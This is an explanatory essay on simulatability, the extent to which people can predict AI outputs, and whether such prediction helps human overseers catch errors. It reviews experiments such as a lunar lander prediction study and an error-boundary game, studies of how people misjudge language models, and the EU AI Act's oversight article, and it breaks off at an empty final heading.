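# Simulatability and human oversight: whether people can predict an AI system well enough to catch its errors

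## Why oversight is said to depend on predicting the AI

Simulatability is the degree to which an observer can correctly predict a system's outputs. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, use it to measure understanding, because someone who can predict what a system will do with a new input has understood something about that system. Outside the field, simulatability matters because it is said to help human oversight, in which a person monitors a system and has the ability and authority to reject, correct or stop it. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) call predictability "a prerequisite for effective human control" of AI, arguing that a person who cannot foresee a malfunction cannot step in before it happens.

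Spelled out, the argument from prediction to oversight has three links:

1. People can predict what the system will do.
2. Explanations of the system improve their predictions.
3. Better predictions lead people to catch errors before anyone acts on them.

Many advanced systems are black boxes, meaning nobody can tell from their workings why they produce a given output. Kandul and colleagues report that researchers have responded to the resulting doubts about predictability by calling for more explainable AI. They also note that prediction doesn't require explanation, since a person who knows how often a system succeeded in the past can predict its performance without knowing how it works. So oversight might still function even if explanations turned out to be useless for prediction, because people could rely on track records or practice instead.

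The claim that prediction is a prerequisite for control is also too weak to justify building explanations. It implies that people who predict a system badly cannot control it, but not that people who predict it well can. The case for explanations depends on a stronger claim, that improving people's predictions helps them catch more errors. Kandul and colleagues did not test this, because their experiment measured only how well people could predict the end of a landing in a lunar lander game after watching part of it. They leave the relation between predictability, trust and control to future research.

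### What it means to simulate a system

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines simulatability strictly. Given the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), a person should be able to work through the calculations by hand and reach the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but says human capacity is so limited that the disagreement can only span several orders of magnitude. Under this definition, simulatability depends on the model's size, whatever its type. A linear model with a very large number of inputs, or a deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a small neural network.

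A decision tree sorts a case by a series of yes-or-no questions, and its size can mean either the number of questions in the whole tree or the number used to sort one case. A full tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but sorting any one case uses only ten, so a person can trace a case in a minute and still be unable to survey the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's usage and caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

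Nobody can do this for a large language model, where a single answer takes billions of arithmetic operations. People may still be able to predict such a system from experience with it or from the reasons it gives for its answers, and this looser ability is what matters for oversight. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define this ability through tests. In one, forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output".

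A hypothetical lender uses a model that rejects anyone who missed a payment in the past year or whose income is at most three times their yearly repayments, and approves everyone else. One applicant has missed no payments, earns 40,000 euros a year and must repay 15,000. The predictor, meaning whoever tries to foresee the model's output, works out that three times 15,000 is 45,000, which is more than the applicant earns, and answers "rejected". That answer counts as correct because it matches the model's output, even if the applicant would have repaid the loan in full.

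Counterfactual simulation starts from a case whose output the person already knows. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person says what would have to change for the model to return a different, desired output. Here, an income above 45,000 euros would do it. They allow for related variants, and in the one that matters for language models, the person predicts the output for a changed input. For example, the person knows that the lender's model rejected the applicant at 40,000 euros and predicts what it will return at 50,000. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model answers yes when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. Someone who reads the explanation will expect the model to answer yes for penguins too, and the test is whether it does.

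An experimenter has to ask for the prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it, to learn what the explanation contributed. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the procedure formally. A model M gives the answer y to an input x. The predictor P sees x, y and a changed input x′ and guesses the model's answer to x′, written P(x, y, x′). P then sees the explanation e and guesses again, written P(x, y, e, x′). The explanation has helped if the second guess matches the model's actual answer, M(x′), more often than the first. Without the first guess as a baseline, an experimenter could credit the explanation with predictions that people would have made anyway.

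Forward and counterfactual tests are not interchangeable, because an explanation method that passes one may do poorly on the other. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) used computer models in place of human users and found that robust explanations, which stay stable between similar inputs, worked best for counterfactual simulation. For forward simulation, explanations that were true to the model and sparse explanations, which name few features, worked equally well, but the sparse ones worked best under time pressure.

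A person carries a mental model from one case to the next, which is a set of working beliefs about how the system behaves and where it fails. Chen and colleagues treat this mental model as a function that maps each new input to the output the person expects, or to a blank if the person cannot tell. They distinguish explanations that support such a function from explanations that are merely faithful, meaning true to what produced the output. For example, a complete printout of an AI model's weights is perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could predict anything from it.

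### Predicting an output and knowing that it is wrong

Suppose the model in Chen and colleagues' example does say that penguins can fly, and two readers predicted this from its explanation. One knows that penguins cannot fly and sees the error. The other has never heard of penguins and sees only the answer they expected. Both predicted the model equally well, but catching the error took knowledge about birds, which further insight into the model would not supply.

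A person can also catch a system's errors without being able to predict its outputs well. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested predictors on sets of texts chosen so that a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, was right on half of them. Someone who knew the correct category for every text and predicted that the classifier would choose it could expect to score only 0.5. The same person could identify every mistake after seeing the classifier's outputs.

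Kandul and colleagues define predictability as the ability to foresee an AI's output, and they add that this ability allows people to detect and prevent its mistakes. But it does so only when people can also tell whether an output is correct. In some tasks this is easy, since anyone can see that a spacecraft has crashed. With a diagnosis or a summary of case law, the user may be unable to tell, and that may be why they consulted the system.

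Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished predicting a system's output from catching its errors from the start. Their simulation tests belong to a class of simplified experiments, open to laypeople, that judge an explanation regardless of whether the output it explains is correct. To test whether an explanation helps people identify errors, they propose experiments in the real application, such as doctors performing diagnoses. They also list as an open problem how to design simple tasks that keep the essence of the real one. A good forward simulation score was therefore always a proxy for usefulness, and researchers still had to check whether it was a fair one.

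A person can score well overall at predicting a system and still miss the failures that an overseer is there to catch. If the system succeeds in 90 cases out of 100, someone who always predicts success is right 90% of the time but foresees none of the ten failures. Kandul and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which people recognise correct outcomes well but miss errors. It leads to overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

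### What prediction could still add

Predicting the AI might still help a supervisor who knows the right output or can find it out, most obviously by giving them more time. A supervisor who recognises a bad output only when it appears has only the time left before it takes effect. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that a decision at the bedside or during the operation of a plant leaves little time to understand an explanation, while a scientist may have hours. When there are only seconds to act, a supervisor who already expects the AI to make errors with a certain kind of patient can be ready to intervene.

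Prediction can also help supervisors decide what to check. Most cannot check everything, so it helps to know the error boundary, the line between the inputs that the system handles correctly and those on which it fails. A track record alone gives the failure rate but not the boundary. Lipton makes a similar point about trust, arguing that before handing control to a model, people should care both how often it is right and on which examples.

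Even a failed prediction can be useful if the person has a good mental model of the system, because an unexpected output is then a sign that something unusual has happened, perhaps a fault in the system or a new kind of input. People who predict the system poorly are surprised so often that they learn little from each surprise.

For example, suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and a user has time to check 20. Assume for now that a check always reveals whether an output is wrong. A user who picks 20 outputs at random finds 2 errors on average, and finds none about one time in ten. Another user, who knows roughly where the system fails, picks 20 outputs that include 7 of the wrong ones and finds all 7. Both users are equally good at judging the outputs they check, so the second user's advantage comes entirely from knowing where to look.

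A user who can predict all 100 outputs will still miss errors that come from a misconception they share with the system. For example, the outputs might be invoices, ten of which apply the wrong tax rate to electronic books, and the user might believe that rate is correct. Because the user checks invoices against this belief, they would find none of the ten errors even with time to check all 100. Checking against an outside source, such as the official tax table, would reveal the errors in the invoices they check. But the user would still have no reason to suspect one invoice more than another, so they would again find an average of 2 errors.

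Lipton's remarks on trust apply to this last user. If a model tends to err only where people also err, handing control to it is not expected to make results worse. If it errs on inputs that people classify correctly, human supervision may always have an advantage. The errors a supervisor needs to catch are therefore mostly ones that people would not make themselves. These errors are also hard to foresee by asking what a sensible person would do, so everyday intuition may be least able to provide a mental model of the system where a supervisor most needs one.

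Surprise helps a user find more errors when the user predicts correct outputs well. Suppose that 8 of the 10 wrong outputs among the same 100 run against the user's expectations, and that the user has time to check 20 outputs. A user who mispredicts 5% of the 90 correct outputs is also surprised by four or five of those, so the user can check all 12 or 13 surprising outputs and find the 8 unexpected errors. A user who mispredicts 40% of the correct outputs has 36 false alarms as well as the 8 errors. By checking 20 of these 44 outputs, that user finds 20 × 8/44 errors on average, which is a little under 4, or roughly half as many.

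But the calculation assumes that errors surprise users. As users learn to predict the system's behaviour, including its mistakes, the mistakes stop surprising them, and predicting a mistake then helps only those users who recognise it as one. I read the numbers as at most an illustration of this dependence.

### Checking without predicting

The most serious objection to the argument is that a user can often verify an output without having predicted it. Few people could say offhand which two whole numbers greater than one multiply to 8,051, but anyone shown 83 and 97 can multiply them to check. A programmer can likewise test code that she would have written differently. For such tasks an overseer needs a quick and reliable test, and if every output has to pass that test, it is unclear what a mental model of the system would add. According to one theory, verifiability determines whether explanations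 help. There is also evidence that transparency can do harm, since in experiments on apartment prices people who saw a transparent model were worse at correcting its mistakes.

The reply is that verification needs time between the output and its consequences, or a way to undo them. A reader can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it. But a steering movement, a dose from an infusion pump or a command that deletes files takes effect at once or nearly so, and checking afterwards may only reveal the damage. Kandul and colleagues have this situation in mind when they speak of timely human intervention.

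Whether a person can check an action before it takes effect depends partly on design. An engineer can often add a pause, so that a payment waits for approval or a software agent asks before it deletes anything. The person can then verify the action like any other output, though this slows the system down and takes up the person's attention. Some actions happen too fast for a person to check, and being able to predict the system does not make oversight possible in those cases either. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention aircraft collision avoidance, which works without human intervention. They hold that a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences, or if study and use have shown well enough that people can trust it.

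Prediction should therefore matter most between these extremes, where a person has time to intervene but not to check everything first. The hypothetical user who can check only 20 of 100 outputs is in this position. If that user could check all 100 against a reliable standard, they would find all ten errors even with no idea how the system behaves.

### What European law assumes

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this argument into a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those that employers use to select job applicants and some that form part of medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected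 performance", and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The article also requires that they be able to decide not to use the system, disregard or reverse its output, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Parts of the article make little sense without prediction, although the word "predict" does not occur in it. Overseers can recognize performance as unexpected only if they had an expectation, and a person who understands a system's limitations knows at least roughly where its error boundary lies. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no measure for providers to show that overseers have these abilities. It also does not require evidence that people who understand a system detect its anomalies.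 The three-link argument likewise assumes this step from prediction to error detection. The provision on automation bias is weaker still, because a person can be well aware of a bias and still give in to it.

The Act relies on verification for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Deployers may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators could require this because an identification can usually wait. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate.

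As of October 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the safety legislation listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the recitals are that technical standards were late and that national authorities were slow to be set up. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly from that date. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

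## Watching a system and guessing whether it will succeed

Article 14 assumes that overseers can tell when a system is likely to fail. Nobody has settled how predictable an AI must be before a person can control it, so Kandul and colleagues propose using human operators as the benchmark. If people find an AI harder to predict than a person doing the same job, they will probably find it harder to control. In their lunar lander experiment, Kandul and colleagues therefore compared people's guesses about an AI pilot with their guesses about a human one.

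### The lunar lander experiment

In the lunar lander game, a player fires a spacecraft's main and side engines to land it between two flags within a time limit. Kandul and colleagues chose the game because its rules are simple and few people have played it, so participants would start with about the same experience. In June 2022, 119 students at a laboratory in Zurich first played 30 rounds each and saw how each round ended. They landed successfully in 10.5% of their attempts on average, and most never landed successfully.

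The students then watched recorded landings, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped at a random point between 50 and 75% of the way through, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. Students got no feedback on their guesses during the task. At the end, the researchers drew one landing from each set of 20 and paid 8 Swiss francs for each of the two that the student had guessed correctly.

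The AI was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. Such networks usually land better than people, so the researchers adjusted the set-up until the AI and the human operator succeeded equally often. But the AI still flew differently from people, who tend to steady the craft above the middle of the screen and then lower it between the flags. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground into the space between them. The researchers had set it only the goal of landing successfully and had not taught it this method.

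Some students knew throughout who was flying. They predicted the AI less well than the human operator, both when the landing succeeded and when it failed:

| Share predicted correctly | AI | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings | 54.2% | 65.9% |

The other students did not know who was flying, but they also predicted the AI less well. They predicted 58.6% of its successes and 57.5% of its failures, compared with 65.6% and 66.2% for the human operator. Prejudice about AI therefore cannot explain the gap, and Kandul and colleagues attribute it to the unfamiliar way the AI flew. Another possibility is that the outcome of a landing that ends in a slide is decided later than that of a straight descent, so a recording that stops at the same point hides more of what matters in the AI's landings. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

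### What a supervisor could do with these guesses

Kandul and colleagues mention that someone who always guessed "success" would have been right 60% of the time, so each set of 20 contained 12 successes and 8 failures. Suppose a supervisor predicts as well as the informed students did, steps in at every landing they expect to fail, and always prevents the crash by doing so. Over 20 landings, the average results would be:

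| Result per 20 landings | AI | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Crashes missed | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Successful landings interrupted | 4.6 | 3.6 |

With the AI, slightly more than half of the interventions would interrupt a landing that was going to succeed. A supervisor who stepped in at nine landings picked at random would prevent 3.6 crashes on average, so watching the AI prevents less than one additional crash per 20 landings, compared with about 1.7 for watching the human operator.

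The informed students were right about 58.6% of the AI's landings overall, slightly worse than if they had always guessed "success". Kandul and colleagues stress that students beat the 50% expected from random guessing, but that is an easier baseline. No student guessed "success" every time, and a supervisor who did would prevent no crashes.

Whether to act on such guesses depends on how bad a crash is compared with a needless intervention. With the AI, the supervisor prevents 4.3 crashes but intervenes needlessly 4.6 times, so acting on the guesses is better than doing nothing only if a crash is at least 1.1 times as bad as a needless intervention. Intervening in every landing would prevent the remaining 3.7 crashes but interrupt 7.4 more successful landings. That is better once a crash is about twice as bad as a needless intervention. The supervisor's guesses about the AI are therefore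 worth using only in a narrow range, when a crash is between 1.1 and 2 times as bad. For the human operator, the range is 0.7 to 3.1.

These figures come from students who were paid the same for correctly predicting a success or a failure. A supervisor who feared crashes would probably predict failure more often, which would prevent more crashes but also interrupt more good landings. Kandul and colleagues suspect that the equal payment also explains why the gap between AI and human operator was similar for successes and failures. They expect supervisors to concentrate on finding an AI's mistakes when it rarely fails.

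A less predictable pilot may also be the better choice if it fails less often. If the AI had failed in 6 landings out of 20 instead of 8, and the supervisor had still foreseen 54.2% of the failures, 2.7 crashes would have gone unprevented. That is the same number as with the human operator, but the supervisor would have interrupted 5.4 successful landings instead of 3.6. Kandul and colleagues likewise say their result is no reason to replace AI systems with people, since many AI systems outperform people and their study was designed to remove that advantage.

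### Confidence and skill

After predicting, the students estimated how many of each set of 20 they had got right, and earned 2 francs for an estimate within one of the true number. On average, their estimates were close to the truth for the AI and slightly too low for the human operator, so they weren't overconfident as a group. But they didn't notice that they had predicted the AI less well. A supervisor who doesn't notice such a difference has no reason to watch the AI more closely or ask for help predicting it.

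Students who landed more of their own attempts at the game were more confident in their predictions but not detectably more accurate. With each additional 10 percentage points of attempts landed, their estimate of their share of correct predictions rose by about 2 points. So teaching supervisors to do a task themselves might only make them overconfident about predicting an AI that does it differently. The evidence is limited because most students never landed, so the comparison depends on the few who did. The study also compared students by their existing skill and did not train them. Kandul and colleagues suggest that future experiments train some participants and measure the effect.

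*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* reports that in another game, people who won more often alongside an AI partner did estimate its abilities better. Winning that game depended on working with the AI, whereas the students in Zurich practised alone. But knowing the partner's abilities may have helped people win, so the result does not show that practice improved their estimates.

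### Learning where a system fails

The Zurich students never saw how the AI's landings ended, so they could not learn, for example, that a certain kind of slide usually fails. The experiment therefore measured how well people predict an unfamiliar system. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied people who saw the result of every decision and lost money if they trusted the AI when it was wrong.

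They define the error boundary as a function f that takes an input x and the AI's recommendation h(x), and returns "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" otherwise. The user's mental model is a function m that returns "true" for the inputs on which the user trusts the AI. This mental model can use only the features that the user sees, which may differ from those the AI uses. The user accepts a wrong recommendation where m is "true" and f is "false", and rejects a correct one where m is "false" and f is "true".

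In their experiment, people worked on an imaginary assembly line and decided whether each object was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it, or press a "compute" button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so accepting earned money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time on that kind of object.

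Bansal and colleagues decided at random which objects were defective, so nobody could learn to recognise defects. Workers could do well only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. If small circles made up a quarter of the objects, a worker who accepted all of Marvin's answers would lose an average of 1 cent per object, and a worker who always pressed the button would earn nothing. A worker who knew this pattern would press the button only for small circles and earn an average of 3 cents per object.

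The researchers hired 25 people for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Workers came closer to the best possible choices as they played. One worker learned to distrust small red circles after losing money on one, but then made several mistakes with small blue ones. The worker realised that colour was irrelevant only after another mistake with a red one. The rule had only two conditions, but this worker took dozens of rounds to learn it and made most of the wrong decisions before round 45.

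Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which left more possible rules to consider. But for a given number of features, they earned more when the rule for a single kind of object had more conditions, because, Bansal and colleagues explain, the errors were then more specific.

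Consistency mattered even more. In some versions Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fit the rule, but always right on the rest. This made it harder for workers to trust Marvin and learn the rule, but the share who chose the best action still rose towards 100%. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and on 15% of the rest. The share choosing the best action then stayed close to 50%, although a worker who knew the rule would have been right at least 85% of the time.

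Incentives may explain part of this failure. When Marvin is wrong on 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its advice on them earns only 1 cent on average, instead of 4. A worker who gave up looking for a pattern and always pressed the button would therefore lose little. The experiment does not show how many workers failed to find the rule and how many thought it hardly worth using.

The results probably make learning look somewhat easier than it was. Bansal and colleagues left out the lowest-performing quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying. That would also have removed some who tried but could not work out where Marvin failed.

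### Predicting the next move of a game-playing agent

Feedback did not help participants in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course, and showed them an agent that controlled a tank in a strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of the four quadrants around it, and participants predicted which one before seeing what it did. This is harder than guessing success or failure, and a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

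One group saw only the agent's moves and their results. The others also received explanations after each move, in one of two forms or both. One form, reward bars, showed the future score the agent predicted for each possible target, split into six parts, such as points gained by damaging an enemy fort and points lost by damaging a friendly one. The agent added the parts and attacked the target with the highest total. If s is the situation, a the target and c the kind of reward, the total is Q(s, a) = Σ Qc(s, a), and each bar shows one Qc.

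Saliency maps highlighted the objects that most influenced these predictions. The researchers made the maps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning an enemy into a friend, and recording how much the agent's predicted score changed.

When participants described at the end how the agent made its decisions, those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. But Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group got better at predicting the agent over the 14 decisions. Describing how a system works and predicting what it will do next seem to be partly separate abilities. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* similarly concludes that people need to analyse an AI's behaviour as well as understand the technology behind it.

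How well people predicted depended mostly on the situation. In four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right. In two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than random guessing. When an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, 77% of participants predicted the wrong target. Many expected the agent to attack the tank because it was weak or dangerous. But none of the agent's six kinds of reward was for damaging a tank, and it ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy.

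*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that people who saw reward bars predicted all three decisions involving enemy tanks better than people who did not. The bars seem to have helped where the agent's goals differed from what a sensible player would want. In three other decisions, people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps did worst, and people who saw no explanation did best. People who saw reward bars also found the explanations more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps did. The group that saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for all the other groups combined.

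The reward bars also exposed a fault that predictions alone might have missed. The agent's reward estimates included large penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. These penalties were left over from training, when it had sometimes chosen targets at random. The agent appeared never to attack a friend if it had an alternative, so its choices looked sound in this respect. Only eight participants described the fault, and all of them had seen the reward bars.

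### When feedback is enough

Both Marvin's users and the people watching the tank saw the result after every decision, but only Marvin's users clearly improved. Marvin's errors followed a fixed rule based on features its users could see, and they saw the same kinds of object repeatedly. The tank agent weighed several goals on maps that kept changing, and participants saw it make only 14 decisions. Feedback therefore seems to help when failures follow a visible pattern that recurs often enough. This is an inference, because no experiment here varied feedback and the regularity of failures separately, and the studies also differ in their tasks and payments. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the people who work with them.

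Outside a game, users may not get feedback. A lender who rejects an applicant on a model's advice never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Reliable systems also give their users few errors to learn from. A user who needs to see ten errors to recognise a pattern would need about 40 outputs from a system that is wrong a quarter of the time, and about 1,000 from one that is wrong 1% of the time. By then the user may have stopped paying attention, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

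Users must also be able to see the features that separate good outputs from bad ones. Bansal and colleagues point out that if an AI uses information the user can't see, two cases can look identical to the user even though the AI handles only one correctly. Its errors will then seem random even if they follow a strict rule.

*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that a lack of knowledge can have a similar effect. Users who were fluent or intermediate in the language developed a better sense of a speech translation system's errors as they used it, while users with only basic skills struggled. Feedback may therefore help users with basic skills the least, even though they depend on the system the most. Incomplete translations and garbled sounds were the clearest signs of an error, and errors related to the topic were the hardest to detect.

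Developers can tell users where a system fails instead of leaving them to find out. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system on different groups of cases and share what they find. Telling Marvin's users that it fails on small circles would have spared them their early losses. But developers can describe only the failures they have found, and they have to keep the description up to date.

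A user's own experience can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which replacing a model with a more accurate one could make the human-AI team perform worse, because the new model failed where users had learned to trust the old one. Suppose an update fixes Marvin's errors on small circles but makes it fail on large blue squares, which make up an eighth of the objects. Marvin's accuracy rises from 75% to 87.5%. A worker who still follows the old rule checks small circles unnecessarily and accepts every large blue square, so their earnings fall from 3 cents per object to half a cent.

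## Judging where a language model will go wrong

Marvin's users could learn its error boundary because Marvin did one job and they saw it fail repeatedly. People ask a language model about tax, poetry and chemistry, perhaps once each, so they have to guess from a few answers how it will do on other kinds of question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this guess and argued that the best model is the one that lets people judge most reliably where it will succeed.

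### Generalizing from one answer

Let b(x) be the probability a person assigns to a model answering question x correctly, and b(x | x′) the probability they assign after seeing how it answered another question, x′. Vafa and colleagues call the rule for updating this belief from the observed answer the human generalization function. For example, someone might give a model a 60% chance of correctly answering a question about metabolism, then lower this to 40% after seeing it fail a chemistry question. Seeing it correctly answer a question about a television sitcom would probably not change the chance they give it of answering an arithmetic question.

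To collect such judgements, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online survey platform. Each person rated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then rated the first question again. They did this for 15 pairs of questions. The survey didn't name any model. The questions came from two standard test collections and covered 79 tasks, from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

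Most randomly chosen pairs did not change anyone's belief, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 judgements. Given one new pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple baseline that used only whether the model's first answer was right. So people generalize in fairly regular ways, even if those ways don't match how language models behave.

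BERT also predicted that people would change their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of pairs) than after a right one (32%). One respondent gave the reason "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. One answers every arithmetic question correctly but no others. The other also answers every multivariable calculus question correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable calculus.

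Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. The user realises that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. The user then sees the second model solve a problem in multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do the easier kind too, and gives it all 300 questions. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but it gets 100 of the 300 wrong.

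The second model also gave 100 more right answers, so the user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That may be true of medical advice, but probably not of ideas for a birthday party.

The user's inference would have been sound for a person, since hardly anyone masters multivariable calculus without knowing single-variable calculus. Real models have also failed to meet such expectations. Meta's Llama-2 70B, released in 2023, correctly answered an economics question about how a household divides extra income between spending and saving. Survey respondents who saw a right answer to that question became more confident that a model could work out ((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)). Llama-2 failed to give the correct answer, −3.

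To measure how well people's beliefs fit different models, Vafa and colleagues gave questions from the same collections to eight models from 2022 and 2023. They compared the answers with the beliefs that people would hold according to BERT. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the belief, each question earns

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Confidence in a right answer earns points, and so does doubt about a wrong one. The number α sets how much more the doubt counts. If a wrong answer costs a user α times what a right answer is worth, the user should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers divided the total by the highest total possible for that model, so perfect foresight would score 1. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

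| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. A likely reason is that GPT-4 answers more questions correctly, and each correct answer makes people more confident that it will answer other questions correctly, including those it will get wrong.

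But the scores do not fully support this conclusion. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so it is roughly the average doubt that people would have had about those answers. On questions that the model got wrong, people would on average have put its chance of success at a little over 60%, for both Alpaca and GPT-4. The researchers also divided by the highest possible total, so GPT-4 got no credit for making fewer errors. The gap of 0.013 could also be due to chance, since it comes from a sample of 500 question pairs. Under a second scoring rule, GPT-4 was still the best model at the 95% threshold and fell to last place only at 99%. These scores therefore do not establish that GPT-4 did worse when people decided where to use it, although the calculus example proves that this can happen with a better model.

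### Expecting a model to be like a person

In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues showed participants answers to chemistry and logic questions, and told them that the answers came from either people or AI systems, but not which. When participants were more confident that a person would answer correctly, that person was right more often. The link between confidence and correct answers was less clear for language models. This fits the idea that people judge a model by rules they learned from judging each other.

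*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) supports the same conclusion. Participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. That is often a reasonable guess about people, since someone who is good at algebra is usually good at fractions.

A similar pattern appeared in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), in which participants predicted what GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a user in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. However, the experiment did not test whether people can foresee a wrong answer.

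### Errors on easy questions

If a model's errors fell only on questions that people find hard, a user could rely on it for easy questions and check the rest. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this works for 32 models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama-2. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transformations of information, such as sorting a patient's drugs alphabetically.

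The researchers surveyed people about how hard they found such questions, then scored each question from 0 to 100 by the estimated percentage of people who would fail it. Unscrambling "efe" into a word scored 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and adding numbers of about 20 digits scored 99.

All the models tended to make more errors on harder questions, so people can partly predict errors from how hard a question seems to them. But in most tasks, the models also failed on some of the easiest questions. No Llama model correctly answered even 60% of the questions at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty and did not clearly improve on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

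Wording also affected whether models answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails when a user writes "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =". They tried 15 phrasings for each task and found that newer models were more consistent, though not at every level of difficulty. So a user who has seen a model answer a question correctly can't be sure it will still do so when the question is reworded.

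Early models often failed by producing something that wasn't an answer, which a user would notice immediately. Later models, trained to follow instructions, were more accurate overall, but their failures were more often plausible wrong answers, which are harder to recognise. They also did not reliably decline to answer more often as the questions got harder.

In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' outputs were correct. People rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can see whether a proposed word uses the right letters. In the other tasks, people could reliably catch errors at hardly any level of difficulty. They could tell which questions were hard, but were not correspondingly more likely to reject the answers. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own field.

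The news site Futurism reports that participants misjudged the accuracy of answers 10 to 40% of the time. That figure may include right answers they rejected as well as wrong ones they accepted, so it isn't necessarily the rate at which they missed errors.

### Judging an answer after reading it

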